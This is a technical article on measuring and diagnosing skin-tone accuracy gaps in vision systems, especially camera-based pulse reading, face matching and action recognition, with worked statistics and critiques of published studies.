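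Many gait programs first reduce each video frame to a black silhouette on a white background, which discards skin colour. Skin tone could still affect how accurately the software cuts out the silhouette. If it misses a bare forearm that blends into the background, the outline loses part of the arm's swing. Scalp hair can change the outline directly, since long hair gives the head a different shape when it is loose than when it is tied up.

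A tester could start by comparing the silhouettes with hand-drawn outlines, separately for each skin tone. To test the matching, the tester would film each person walking on at least two days in different clothes, then count false matches and false non-matches in each group, as with faces. A group of 50 people would give 50 same-person comparisons and 1,225 comparisons between different people, but all of them would involve the same 50 bodies.

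## Testing cameras that read the pulse

A camera that reads the pulse relies on changes in skin colour that are too small for people to see. Pigment therefore interferes with it more directly than with a hand tracker, a face matcher or a pedestrian detector.

Researchers call the technique remote photoplethysmography. According to *An open-source remote heart rate imaging method with practical apparatus and algorithms*, it became popular after Verkruysse, Svaasand and Nelson showed that an affordable consumer camera could measure the pulse in ordinary room light.

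### From video to heart rate

Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the small vessels of the face. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs green light, so the skin reflects slightly less of it just after each beat. According to *Photoplethysmography for demarcation of cutaneous squamous cell carcinoma*, the camera's green channel carries the strongest pulse signal because haemoglobin absorbs green light better than red, and green light reaches deeper into the skin than blue.

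The software finds the face and averages the colour of its skin pixels in every frame. One pixel's noise usually hides the pulse, but averaging 10,000 pixels makes independent noise 100 times smaller. The averages form a wavy line over time. A filter then removes changes too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat, often keeping 0.7 to 2.5 cycles per second, or 42 to 150 beats per minute (bpm). The software then splits the line into its component frequencies and reports the strongest one as the pulse rate. For example, 1.2 cycles per second is 72 bpm.

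Turning the head changes the camera's red, green and blue signals by similar proportions, whereas the pulse changes green most. Two widely used formulas, CHROM and POS, combine the three signals so that most of the shared change cancels out. Neural networks learn to separate the pulse from head movement by training on videos paired with a contact sensor's readings.

### What weakens the signal

Some light reflects off the skin's surface as glare, which carries no pulse signal. Melanin weakens only the light that enters the skin, so the pulse signal shrinks by a larger proportion than the face's overall brightness. A longer exposure helps, but it can push pixels with glare to maximum brightness, where they can't show small changes.

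Video compression saves space by discarding small differences between frames, so it can remove the pulse signal. Movement can be worse than random noise when it is regular. Someone who nods 1.5 times a second can produce a false peak at 90 bpm, and a longer recording strengthens that peak as well as the true one.

Beards cover skin, so they remove part of the signal. If a beard hides 40% of the area that the software averages, the pulse signal in the average weakens by about 40%, even if the beard adds no noise.

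### The cost of a weaker pulse

Suppose the average green value rises and falls by 0.2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale with each beat, and the camera leaves random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 steps in each frame's average. The signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the strength of the pulse's peak compared with the typical noise at other frequencies, is

N × A² / (4σ²)

where N is the number of frames, A the size of the pulse and σ the noise. A 10-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, so the ratio is 300 × 0.04 / 0.64, or about 18.8. If melanin halves the pulse and the noise stays the same, the ratio falls to a quarter of that because A is squared. Engineers call this a loss of 6 decibels (dB), on a scale where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Restoring the ratio takes four times as many frames:

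| Pulse size | Clip length | Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong frequency chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 steps | 10 s | 18.8 (12.7 dB) | under 0.1% of clips |
| 0.1 steps | 10 s | 4.7 (6.7 dB) | about 28% |
| 0.1 steps | 40 s | 18.8 (12.7 dB) | about 0.2% |

The last column assumes that the heart rate is steady and that the software picks the strongest of the frequencies it can tell apart. It can tell apart 19 frequencies in a 10-second recording and 73 in a 40-second one. By the same formula, the beard that hides 40% of the skin would require a recording 2.8 times as long.

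The software reports the right heart rate as long as the pulse is the tallest peak, even if it is faint, but once a noise peak is taller, the reading can suddenly be wrong by tens of beats per minute. This may be one reason why studies of wearables disagree. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) notes that several studies found larger heart-rate errors on darker skin, while one found no significant effect across six devices. It adds that heart rate depends only on the pulse's timing, whereas blood pressure estimates also use its height and shape, which pigment may distort more.

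Longer recordings help less in practice because heart rate drifts. Mishra replaced the camera's signal with an artificial wave that followed the true heart rate, then reduced each recording to one heart rate in the usual way. The result was still off by 1.2 to 1.6 bpm on average in four of five datasets. Short clips are still worse, with POS averaging an error of 5.13 bpm on whole recordings and 6.59 bpm on 10-second windows.

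### Evidence of a gap

Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Skin Type and Gender* (2020), pooled three datasets with 417 videos of 73 people. Four earlier studies that had looked at skin type had at most 23 people each. The team ran four formula-based methods and a neural network on the videos and compared the results with contact sensors. These are the results for CHROM:

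| Fitzpatrick type | People | Videos | Average error | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 12 | 3.42 bpm | −0.16 dB |
| II | 23 | 181 | 4.09 bpm | 0.38 dB |
| III | 22 | 148 | 4.23 bpm | 0.37 dB |
| IV | 20 | 58 | 2.14 bpm | 1.42 dB |
| V | 6 | 14 | 3.23 bpm | 1.06 dB |
| VI | 2 | 4 | 13.58 bpm | −4.34 dB |

The published counts add up to 74 people, one more than the stated total. The average error is about four times as high for skin type VI as for type V, although the text describes the increase as threefold. The signal-to-noise ratio is 5.4 dB lower for type VI, close to the effect of halving the amplitude of the pulse signal.

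But the type VI result comes from four videos of two people. The paper also reports a root-mean-square error, which weights large mistakes more heavily, of 18.98 bpm. If each video produced one heart rate, both error figures would fit three videos with errors of about 6 bpm and one with an error of about 37 bpm, so a single bad recording could account for most of the gap. Both people also came from a dataset that filmed participants while provoking emotions, so their faces may have moved more than those in the other datasets. Nowara and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to generalise from two people.

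The neural network beat the formulas on skin types II to IV, which made up nearly all of its training set, but on type VI its signal-to-noise ratio was −10.35 dB, the worst of the five methods. The formulas need no training and also did worse on type VI, so the training data can't fully explain the network's poor result.

In *Evaluation of biases in remote photoplethysmography methods*, Dasari, Prakash and colleagues (2021) compared five methods with a finger oximeter. They filmed seated people indoors in India and Sierra Leone for two minutes each with a Samsung phone, and analysed 44 people from each country. For every method, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test showed no significant difference between the two countries' pulse rates, and the team suggested that skin tone might not be critical.

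The test can't support that conclusion, because it compared the pulse rates that the software reported rather than its errors. Software that gave everyone a random number between 60 and 90 would usually pass. The reported average error of 0.94 bpm is also misleading because it averages five methods whose errors point in opposite directions:

| Method | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
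| CHROM | −6.40 bpm | 14.15 bpm |
| POS | 9.59 bpm | 14.14 bpm |
| BKF | 0.72 bpm | 6.99 bpm |
| Spherical Mean | 14.92 bpm | 7.50 bpm |
| DeepPhys | −14.11 bpm | 12.24 bpm |

The methods' average absolute error was 9.1 bpm. Nine videos had especially large errors, linked to movement, poor or changing light, or a second person in view. A larger share of these videos came from Sierra Leone, which could reflect skin tone, the rooms or both. The study would be much more informative if it compared each person's error with a measurement of their skin.

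Tremmel, Bodala and schraefel (2023), in *Exploring Low Cost Non-Contact Detection of Biosignals for HCI*, examined how errors varied with skin tone. They filmed 18 people with a webcam under a bright lamp and compared the camera's heart rate readings with those from electrodes. They excluded two people from the analysis, one because make-up made the pulse unreadable and the other because loose hair confused the face detector. Median errors were 3.3 to 4.5 bpm, depending on the task. The software was almost perfect on the lightest faces and off by up to 10 bpm on darker ones.

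Tremmel and colleagues estimated skin tone from the greyscale brightness of the face in the video. Because the lamp was the same for everyone, this is more reliable than a label from uncontrolled footage, but it isn't a direct measurement of skin. The 48 points in their plot come from only 16 people, with three points each. The clips lasted 10 or 20 seconds, short enough for a weak pulse to cause large errors. The researchers suspected that the webcam's internal compression increased the errors, but they didn't test another camera. To avoid hair on the forehead, they averaged only the lower half of the face, where beards grow, and they didn't measure the effect of beards.

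In *The Evaluation of Remote Monitoring Technology Across Participants With Different Skin Tones*, Talukdar, De Deus and Sehgal (2023) compared a camera system with a medical device on about 330 videos of 90 people and concluded that skin tone did not affect the results. The study has authors from a company in the field.

### Google's accuracy targets

In two studies, Google set an accuracy target for each skin-tone group. In the first, participants held a fingertip over a phone's rear camera. In *Prospective validation of smartphone-based heart rate and respiratory rate measurement algorithms*, Bae, Borac and colleagues (2022) recruited 95 people in three skin-tone groups of similar size and measured the color of their cheeks with a colorimeter. The target was an average error below 5% in every group, and the errors were 1.8% for the lightest group, 1.3% for the middle one and 1.8% for the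 darkest. But in people with dark skin, fingertips have much less pigment than cheeks, and a finger pressed against the lens can't move far. The results therefore don't show that a camera can read the pulse equally well from a dark-skinned face.

The second study, *Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera* (Teasley and Poh, 2026), describes a research system that records eight seconds of facial video after someone unlocks a phone with their face. Google trained and tested it on more than 350,000 clips from nearly 700 people. The study grouped participants by the three Monk skin tone bands that the FDA later proposed, with at least a third in the darkest band. The system had to keep the average error below 10% in each band, and the bands' errors had to be within 5 percentage points of each other. The second target resembles an equivalence test.

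For the everyday part of the study, 231 people used their own phones for eight days while wearing a chest strap that recorded the heart's electrical activity. That is a good reference because pigment doesn't affect it. The results for 101 people whom Google had kept aside for testing were:

| Monk steps | Average error | Error at 70 bpm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 5.04% | 3.5 bpm |
| 5 to 7 | 5.12% | 3.6 bpm |
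| 8 to 10 | 7.84% | 5.5 bpm |

The system met both targets, and none of the 15 published models that Google ran on the same clips stayed below 10% in all three bands. This is the strongest evidence so far that a camera can read the pulse usefully on dark skin in ordinary conditions. Some of the system's lead may come from its training on recordings from the same studies.

The error was still more than 50% higher in the darkest band than in the lightest. The targets also allow a wide gap between bands, since errors of 4.5% in one and 9% in another would meet both targets.

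The published errors exclude readings whose confidence was too low. Teasley and Poh report that the share of successful readings was lower for medium skin and lowest for dark skin, but their article doesn't give the figures. Part of the gap therefore appears as missing readings instead of errors, as it does with the confidence cutoff in face classification.

Missing readings also affect the system's estimate of resting heart rate, which combines many readings over a day. Google calculated it only for the 90 people who had at least one day with 20 or more readings, and got an estimate on 73.6% of their days. The average error met the 5 bpm target from the start for the two lighter bands, but only from the third day for the darkest band.

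### Few recordings with skin-tone labels

Outside Google, researchers mostly test on a handful of public datasets. *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* (Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi, 2025) reviewed 100 studies that used them. The most popular dataset, UBFC-rPPG, appeared in 26% of the studies, and its participants are mostly white. BP4D+, one of the few ethnically varied datasets, appeared in fewer than 5%.

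Many datasets record no skin tone, so Bondarenko and colleagues converted ethnic labels into steps on the Monk scale. They call this imprecise, and it is too coarse to show how many people had very dark skin, because their "Black & Latino" category covers steps 4 to 10. They also had two raters judge skin tone in one dataset, and the ratings never differed by more than one step. But one rater gave everybody the same score, so the agreement mainly shows that the people in that dataset had similar skin tones.

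Mishra could compare error by Fitzpatrick type in only two people, because only two of the 111 people in the study's five public datasets had Fitzpatrick labels. Both came from MMPD, a set of phone videos, and were the only MMPD participants Mishra had. The average error was 5.51 bpm for the person with type III skin and 10.15 bpm for the person with type IV.

With only one person of each type, any difference in the two faces, their lighting or their movement could explain the gap. Estimating ITA from the videos didn't help, for the reasons given in the section on recording skin tone.

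High accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on dark skin. The same is true of small new studies. In *Facial video photoplethysmography for measuring average and quasi-instantaneous heart rate*, a phone camera measured heart rate to within 1 bpm in 99.8% of 10-second readings, but the participants were mostly young, white and sitting still.

### Proposed repairs

Changing the formula is the easiest fix. In the pooled data from 2020, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by 5.4 dB between skin types V and VI with CHROM, and by more than 7 dB with POS. That favours CHROM, but the data included only two people of type VI, so the ranking could easily change. Mishra's new method combines CHROM and POS, gives less weight to frequencies that also appear in the person's movements or the background light, and tracks the heart rate from second to second. It cut the average error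 on 10-second windows from 6.59 bpm with POS to 5.05 bpm. Mishra says the recordings include almost no dark-skinned people, so nobody knows whether the method narrows the gap.

That method also gives each reading a confidence score. Withholding the fifth of the 10-second windows with the lowest scores lowered the error from 4.06 to 2.33 bpm. A tester measuring people with varied skin would need to check whose readings the software withholds.

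More varied training data is the best-tested fix, thanks to Google's study, but that study doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Doing so would require training the same network twice, once with few dark-skinned people and once with many. Others have tried to fill the gap with synthetic data. *Synthetic Generation of Face Videos With Plethysmograph Physiology* (2022) generates face videos with a built-in pulse, and Bozkurt (2022), in *Improving Skin Color Diversity in Remote-PPG Using Synthetic Subjects*, adds artificial people with varied skin colours. If the artificial pulse is too strong on dark skin, the network will train on an easier problem than the real one, so the test has to use real faces. *Synthetic Generation of Face Videos With Plethysmograph Physiology* also produced a suitable test set, UCLA-rPPG, with 503 one-minute videos of 102 people of varied skin tones.

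Hardware could strengthen the signal. Nowara and colleagues suggest near-infrared cameras, since melanin absorbs less at those wavelengths. But they note that the pulse is also weaker there, so movement disturbs the reading more easily, and that no public dataset had enough varied people to test the idea. Tremmel and colleagues recommend webcams with little compression and no automatic exposure. Teasley and Poh suggest adjusting the exposure or taking extra readings when a reading fails. The extra readings would provide some of the additional recording time that a weak pulse needs.

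An artificial finger could help with early tests. *Evaluation of skin pigmentation effect on photoplethysmography signals* (Osorio-Sanchez, May and Kyriacou, 2025) describes one built with a pulsing silicone vessel and interchangeable pale, medium and dark skin layers, so that researchers can change the pigment while keeping the pulse the same. The study used a contact sensor, but a camera could film a similar model.

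Radar avoids the optical problem because it detects the tiny chest movements caused by each heartbeat, and melanin has almost no effect on radio waves. A system that combined radar with a camera could rely on the radar when the pulse in the video is faint. However, breathing and fidgeting move the chest much more than the heart does, and clothing or body shape could create new gaps. A fair test would record the same people with both sensors at once, using electrodes as the reference, and report the error and the share of failed readings in each skin-tone band for the camera alone, the radar alone and the combination. If the combination did no better than radar alone on dark skin, the camera would not be helping the people the combined system was meant to help.

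## Finding the cause of a gap and checking a repair

A system can do worse on dark skin for several reasons, and each needs a different repair. New training images won't restore detail that the camera never recorded, and a brighter lamp won't fix a badly placed threshold. To tell the causes apart, a tester changes one thing, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the gap moves:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Evidence for it |
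|---|---|---|
| Skin colour alone | The skin of a computer-rendered person | Errors change although the movement is identical |
| Optics or camera settings | The light or exposure on the same people | The gap shrinks when the camera records everyone's skin equally well |
| Threshold | The cut-off applied to scores already recorded | The gap disappears when each group has its own threshold |
| Training data | The mix of people, with the same network and number of images | The gap shrinks after retraining |
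| Reliance on colour | Training images with altered colours | The gap shrinks once colour stops being a useful cue |

The shaving test described earlier does the same job for body hair.

### Changing skin tone alone

Rendering a video makes it possible to change a person's skin and nothing else, which filming can't do. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) tested programs that name what a person in a video is doing, such as jogging or drinking. They rendered 8,400 short videos, covering every combination of 7 skin textures, 20 actions, 10 motions per action, 2 camera distances and 3 backgrounds. The motions came from motion-capture recordings, so the seven versions of a cartwheel differed only in the actor's skin.

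The team tried five models trained on the same collection of real videos. Two did little better than chance on the rendered videos, so the team dropped them and kept MViT, SlowFast and TC-CLIP. Camera distance and background strongly affected the results. A camera one metre away left the limbs of someone doing a cartwheel out of frame, and models labelled videos set in an autumn park "golf" whatever the actor was doing. The team therefore chose the best camera distance and background for each action, which left 1,400 videos, with each of 200 motions rendered in seven skin textures.

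For each pair of textures, the researchers counted how often a model's answer changed when only the skin texture changed. All three models changed some answers. In one example, a model correctly labelled a lighter-skinned actor's cartwheel but called a darker-skinned actor's identical movement capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art. TC-CLIP was the most accurate of the three and also changed its answers most often.

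An audit should report accuracy for each texture as well as the rate of changed answers, because an answer can change without getting worse. Suppose a model is right on only one of the two versions for 30 of the 200 motions. If it is right on the lighter actor for 15 of those and on the darker actor for the other 15, it is equally accurate on both. If the split is 20 to 10, it is 5 points less accurate on the darker actor, but the rate of changed answers is the same. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time even if the model were equally accurate on both, so a test with 200 motions can easily miss a 5-point gap.

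### Correcting for 21 comparisons

Seven textures make 21 pairs. Băltărețu and colleagues tested whether some pairs changed the answers more often than others, and several had p-values below 0.05. As with the 15 pairs of skin types earlier, testing this many pairs creates false alarms. If the 21 tests were independent and no pair truly differed from the others, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%.

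The Bonferroni correction divides the significance cutoff by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 21, or about 0.0024. Multiplying each p-value by 21 and keeping the 0.05 cutoff is equivalent, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.21. After this correction, nearly all the significant differences were no longer significant. The paper's abstract mentions "systematic errors across groups", which is more than the corrected results support.

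Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the difference that a test can detect with 80% power from about 2.8 standard errors to 3.9, so detecting a difference of the same size takes nearly twice as many motions. A tester can avoid most of this increase by planning a single test in advance, such as whether accuracy falls as the measured lightness of the rendered skin falls. Băltărețu and colleagues had no lightness scale because their textures came in seven labelled categories.

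### Whether a null result on rendered skin counts

Băltărețu and colleagues offer two explanations for the null result. The models may react to appearance in general without treating any pair of skin tones specially, or the videos may not be realistic enough to reveal a bias.

The second explanation is hard to rule out. The rendered scenes had uniform lighting, so the test couldn't have detected a gap that appears only in dim rooms or against a bright window. It could show only whether a model associates skin colour with certain actions. The team also chose camera distances and backgrounds using one skin texture, which may have favoured that texture over the other six.

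Two controls would make a null result more convincing. The tester could change the brightness of the actor's shirt by as much as the skin changed. If this alters as many answers as changing the skin did, the model is sensitive to appearance in general, not skin in particular. The tester could also film a few real people with different skin tones doing the same actions, to check that the models' errors on rendered people predict their errors on real ones. For a system like EgoTouch, the rendering would also have to reproduce the dent and shadow under a fingertip.

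### Changing the light on the same people

Optics and camera settings are easier to test with real people. The tester fixes the camera and the participant's arm, records a set of touches on automatic exposure, and then produces two more versions:

- The same footage, brightened by software until the skin reaches a target brightness.
- New footage under a stronger lamp, with the skin at the same target brightness.

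If brightening the footage in software closes the gap, the network probably handles dark pictures badly, and more varied training images might fix it. If only the new footage closes it, the first recording lost detail that no software can recover. If neither helps, exposure isn't the main cause. Changing the lamp is better than lengthening the exposure, which blurs a moving finger. Software brightening is a poor substitute for light because it amplifies noise, which recognition software can treat as facial features, according to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022).

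No published study appears to have run this experiment across the full range of skin tones. The closest evidence comes from sorting existing photographs by brightness. In the mugshot-style pictures that Wu and colleagues studied, about 60% of those of Caucasian people fell in the brightness range that gave the best accuracy, compared with about a quarter of those of African-American people. At a threshold giving Caucasian men about one false match per 10,000 comparisons, African-American women had 49 when both faces in a pair were underexposed and 33 when both were in the middle of the brightness range. Exposure therefore explains part of the gap, but the false match rate for the well-exposed pictures was still 34 times that of Caucasian men. A commercial matcher had a ratio of 2.7 on the same kind of pictures, so much of the remaining gap depends on the software.

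*Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist* examined wearable sensors, which shine their own light into the skin. In one of its two groups of recordings, darker skin went with a weaker signal only after the analysis accounted for light intensity. Stronger light may have made up for the pigment, which hints that adjusting the light could help. However, the other group showed no such weakening.

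### Changing the threshold

A threshold test needs no new recordings because it uses scores the system has already produced. The tester sets a threshold for each group so that all groups have the same false positive rate. If their miss rates are then equal, the system separates positives from negatives equally well for each group, and one group's scores are only shifted. If a gap remains, the scores are less informative for the group with the higher miss rate.

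Separate thresholds are useful for diagnosis but misleading for reporting a repair, because most products use one threshold for everybody. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) compares a smaller and a larger face matcher. With a separate threshold for each ethnic group, the larger matcher looked fairer, because its accuracy had a standard deviation across groups of 0.67 points, against 0.93 for the smaller one. With one shared threshold, the larger matcher's false match rates were more uneven across groups, with a Gini coefficient of 0.88 against 0.64.

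That second comparison is less reliable than it looks because it may rest on only 11 false matches across four groups. The published coefficients on this test set differ in steps of about 0.06, which is consistent with that total. The rise from 0.64 to 0.88 could come from two false matches falling in different groups.

### Changing the training data

Retraining isolates the effect of training data if the network, the number of people and the number of images all stay the same. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, did this with 89 mixes of 5,000 people, using 18 photographs of each. They then tested how often each network could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Three of the mixes show what balance did:

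| People in training (African / Asian / Caucasian / Indian) | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 / 1,250 / 1,250 / 1,250 | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 9.0 |
| 2,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 74.5% | 71.9% | 80.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 8.5 |
| 1,250 / 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,750 | 72.0% | 72.4% | 78.6% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 6.6 |

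Using equal numbers of faces from each group left an accuracy gap of 9 points. Replacing some of the other faces with African faces raised accuracy on African faces by nearly 3 points and barely changed accuracy on the rest. Small differences between mixes may be noise, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points and the best of 89 mixes will look good partly by luck.

Training only on a group's own faces wasn't always best for that group. A network trained only on Asian faces was right on 71.8% of pairs of Asian faces, while one trained only on Caucasian faces was right on 76.4% of them. One possible reason is that the Asian and Indian training photographs contained more large, tightly framed faces than the test photographs did. Including the same number of people from each group doesn't guarantee that their photographs are equally useful for training.

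Uneven test pictures can also cause part of a gap. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, found that sets with equal numbers of people per group still varied widely in brightness, head pose and image quality. On one such set, Asian women had 53 times the false match rate of White men. Wu and Bowyer then built a set from the same source, filtering for those factors and removing mislabelled identities, and the ratio was 16. For Black women, it fell only from 36 to 30. Retraining can't remove the part of a gap that comes from the test pictures, so an engineer who doesn't check them may add training data for no benefit.

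Some gaps come from the faces being compared. In the beard experiment by Ozturk and colleagues, the gap in d-prime between the easiest and hardest kinds of pair was 0.99 with only clean-shaven men in training and 1.00 with an equal mix. The equal mix raised accuracy on the hardest pairs, in which a Caucasian man had a beard in one photograph and not in the other. Among existing matchers trained on 500,000 to 12 million images, accuracy on every kind of pair rose with the number of training images, but so did the gap between kinds.

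Earlier work on gender and race gave similar results. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) describes retraining on seven mixes of men and women, and Pangelinan and colleagues cite it as evidence that balancing the numbers isn't an effective way to equalise accuracy. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) reports a matcher that told African-American faces apart at least as well as Caucasian ones, even though its training data wasn't balanced.

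Linghu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that balanced training improves the average score for pairs of strangers, but false matches come from the few strangers who look most alike. They therefore added a training penalty that pushes apart the most similar strangers within each ethnic group. Compared with the same network without the penalty, it made false matches more even across ethnic groups in all six of their tests with balanced training data, and slightly raised the share of same-person pairs that the matcher recognised. The improvement was small on some tests, but seeing it in all six is more convincing than any single result.

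How a team defines balance in its training data may matter too. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) replaces racial categories with a continuous label and reports that using this label to choose training images worked better than removing people at random.

### Taking colour away as a cue

A network trained only on colour pictures may fail on grey ones just because they are unfamiliar, so failing on grey pictures doesn't prove that it relies on skin colour. Xu and colleagues, whose skin-finding programs appeared in the first section, changed the training images instead. They made 15 altered copies of each one by rotating its hues, fading its colours in steps down to grey, or darkening it. The correct outline of the skin stayed the same, so the network had to learn texture and context.

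They did this with two networks, U-Net and FCN. These are the scores out of 100 on normal test pictures:

| Fitzpatrick type | U-Net before | U-Net after | FCN before | FCN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 87.2 | 90.9 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| II | 89.6 | 91.3 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| III | 90.4 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| IV | 91.0 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| V | 92.0 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 90.1 |
| VI | 84.7 | 86.1 | 83.4 | 83.0 |

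The method reduced the reliance on colour. On grey pictures, U-Net's overlap with the correct outline rose from 0.6% to 69%. But the skin-tone gap changed little. U-Net's gap between its best and worst types narrowed from 7.3 to 5.3 points, partly because its score on type V fell, while FCN's widened from 6.6 to 7.4. Reliance on colour therefore explains little of the problem on type VI skin. Faint texture or the small number of dark-skinned people in the training images are more likely causes.

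Xu and colleagues also ran the networks on a face collection with similar numbers of people from four ethnic groups, and concluded that their method worked almost uniformly across the groups. That collection has no hand-drawn outlines, so they measured the share of each face box that the networks labelled as skin. A network that wrongly labels hair or background as skin would score higher on this measure.

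### Checking a repair

Once a team has a likely cause and a fix, it needs to test the fix on new participants. The developers may have tuned the fix to the people who revealed the gap, and the group that scores worst in a noisy test often does so partly by chance. On Google's hand-tracking card, for example, chance alone would make the worst skin type look about 1.1 points worse than average, so a second test would probably show an improvement for that group even if nobody had changed the software.

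Testing the old and new versions on the same new people avoids this problem. In a test of 200 people with dark skin, the new version might work for 20 people on whom the old one failed and fail for 4 on whom the old one worked. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) presents the consented benchmark described earlier, which could supply new people for tests of detection or pose. A team that repeatedly tunes its system on those images will need another set for testing.

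The protocol also has to stay the same, including the lighting, the skin-tone groups, the reference labels and the rules for excluding recordings. The report should give both missed and false touches, because a lower threshold can reduce missed touches on dark skin simply by accepting more false ones.

Finally, the team should publish the errors for every group, because the gap alone can't show whether anyone benefited. Suppose a hand tracker misses 6% of lighter hands and 16% of darker ones, and 80% of its users have lighter skin. These invented repairs all reduce the gap to 3 points:

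| Version | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 16% | 10 points | 8.0% |
| Repair A | 5% | 8% | 3 points | 5.6% |
| Repair B | 13% | 16% | 3 points | 13.6% |
| Repair C | 9% | 12% | 3 points | 9.6% |

Repair A makes the tracker better for everyone. Repair B makes it worse for most users and better for none. Repair C makes it better for people with darker skin but worse for everyone else. A company might defend that trade-off, but it should disclose it.

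In published results, a gap sometimes shrinks while the system gets worse. The last mix in Gwilliam and colleagues' table has the smallest gap, mostly because accuracy on Caucasian faces fell by 2 points. Accuracy on African faces rose by only 0.3. The mix with 2,000 African people has a wider gap but is the better repair. Dim light can also make a system look fairer. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested detectors on artificially damaged pictures. The odds of an error were 9% higher for darker-skinned people in bright light and only 3% higher in dim light, but the overall error measure rose from 7.8% to 12.5%. A later version, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), again found that gaps generally shrank in dim light, although every model did worse on darker skin.

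When Pangelinan and colleagues selected pairs of photographs by brightness, the average same-person score rose for both groups of women. The selection that raised scores most, by 5.9% for Caucasian and 3.7% for African-American women, narrowed the gap by only 31%. The selection mentioned in the first section narrowed the gap by 57.6% but raised scores less, by 4.7% and 1.3%. A team that judged these two selections only by the gap would choose the one that helped both groups less.
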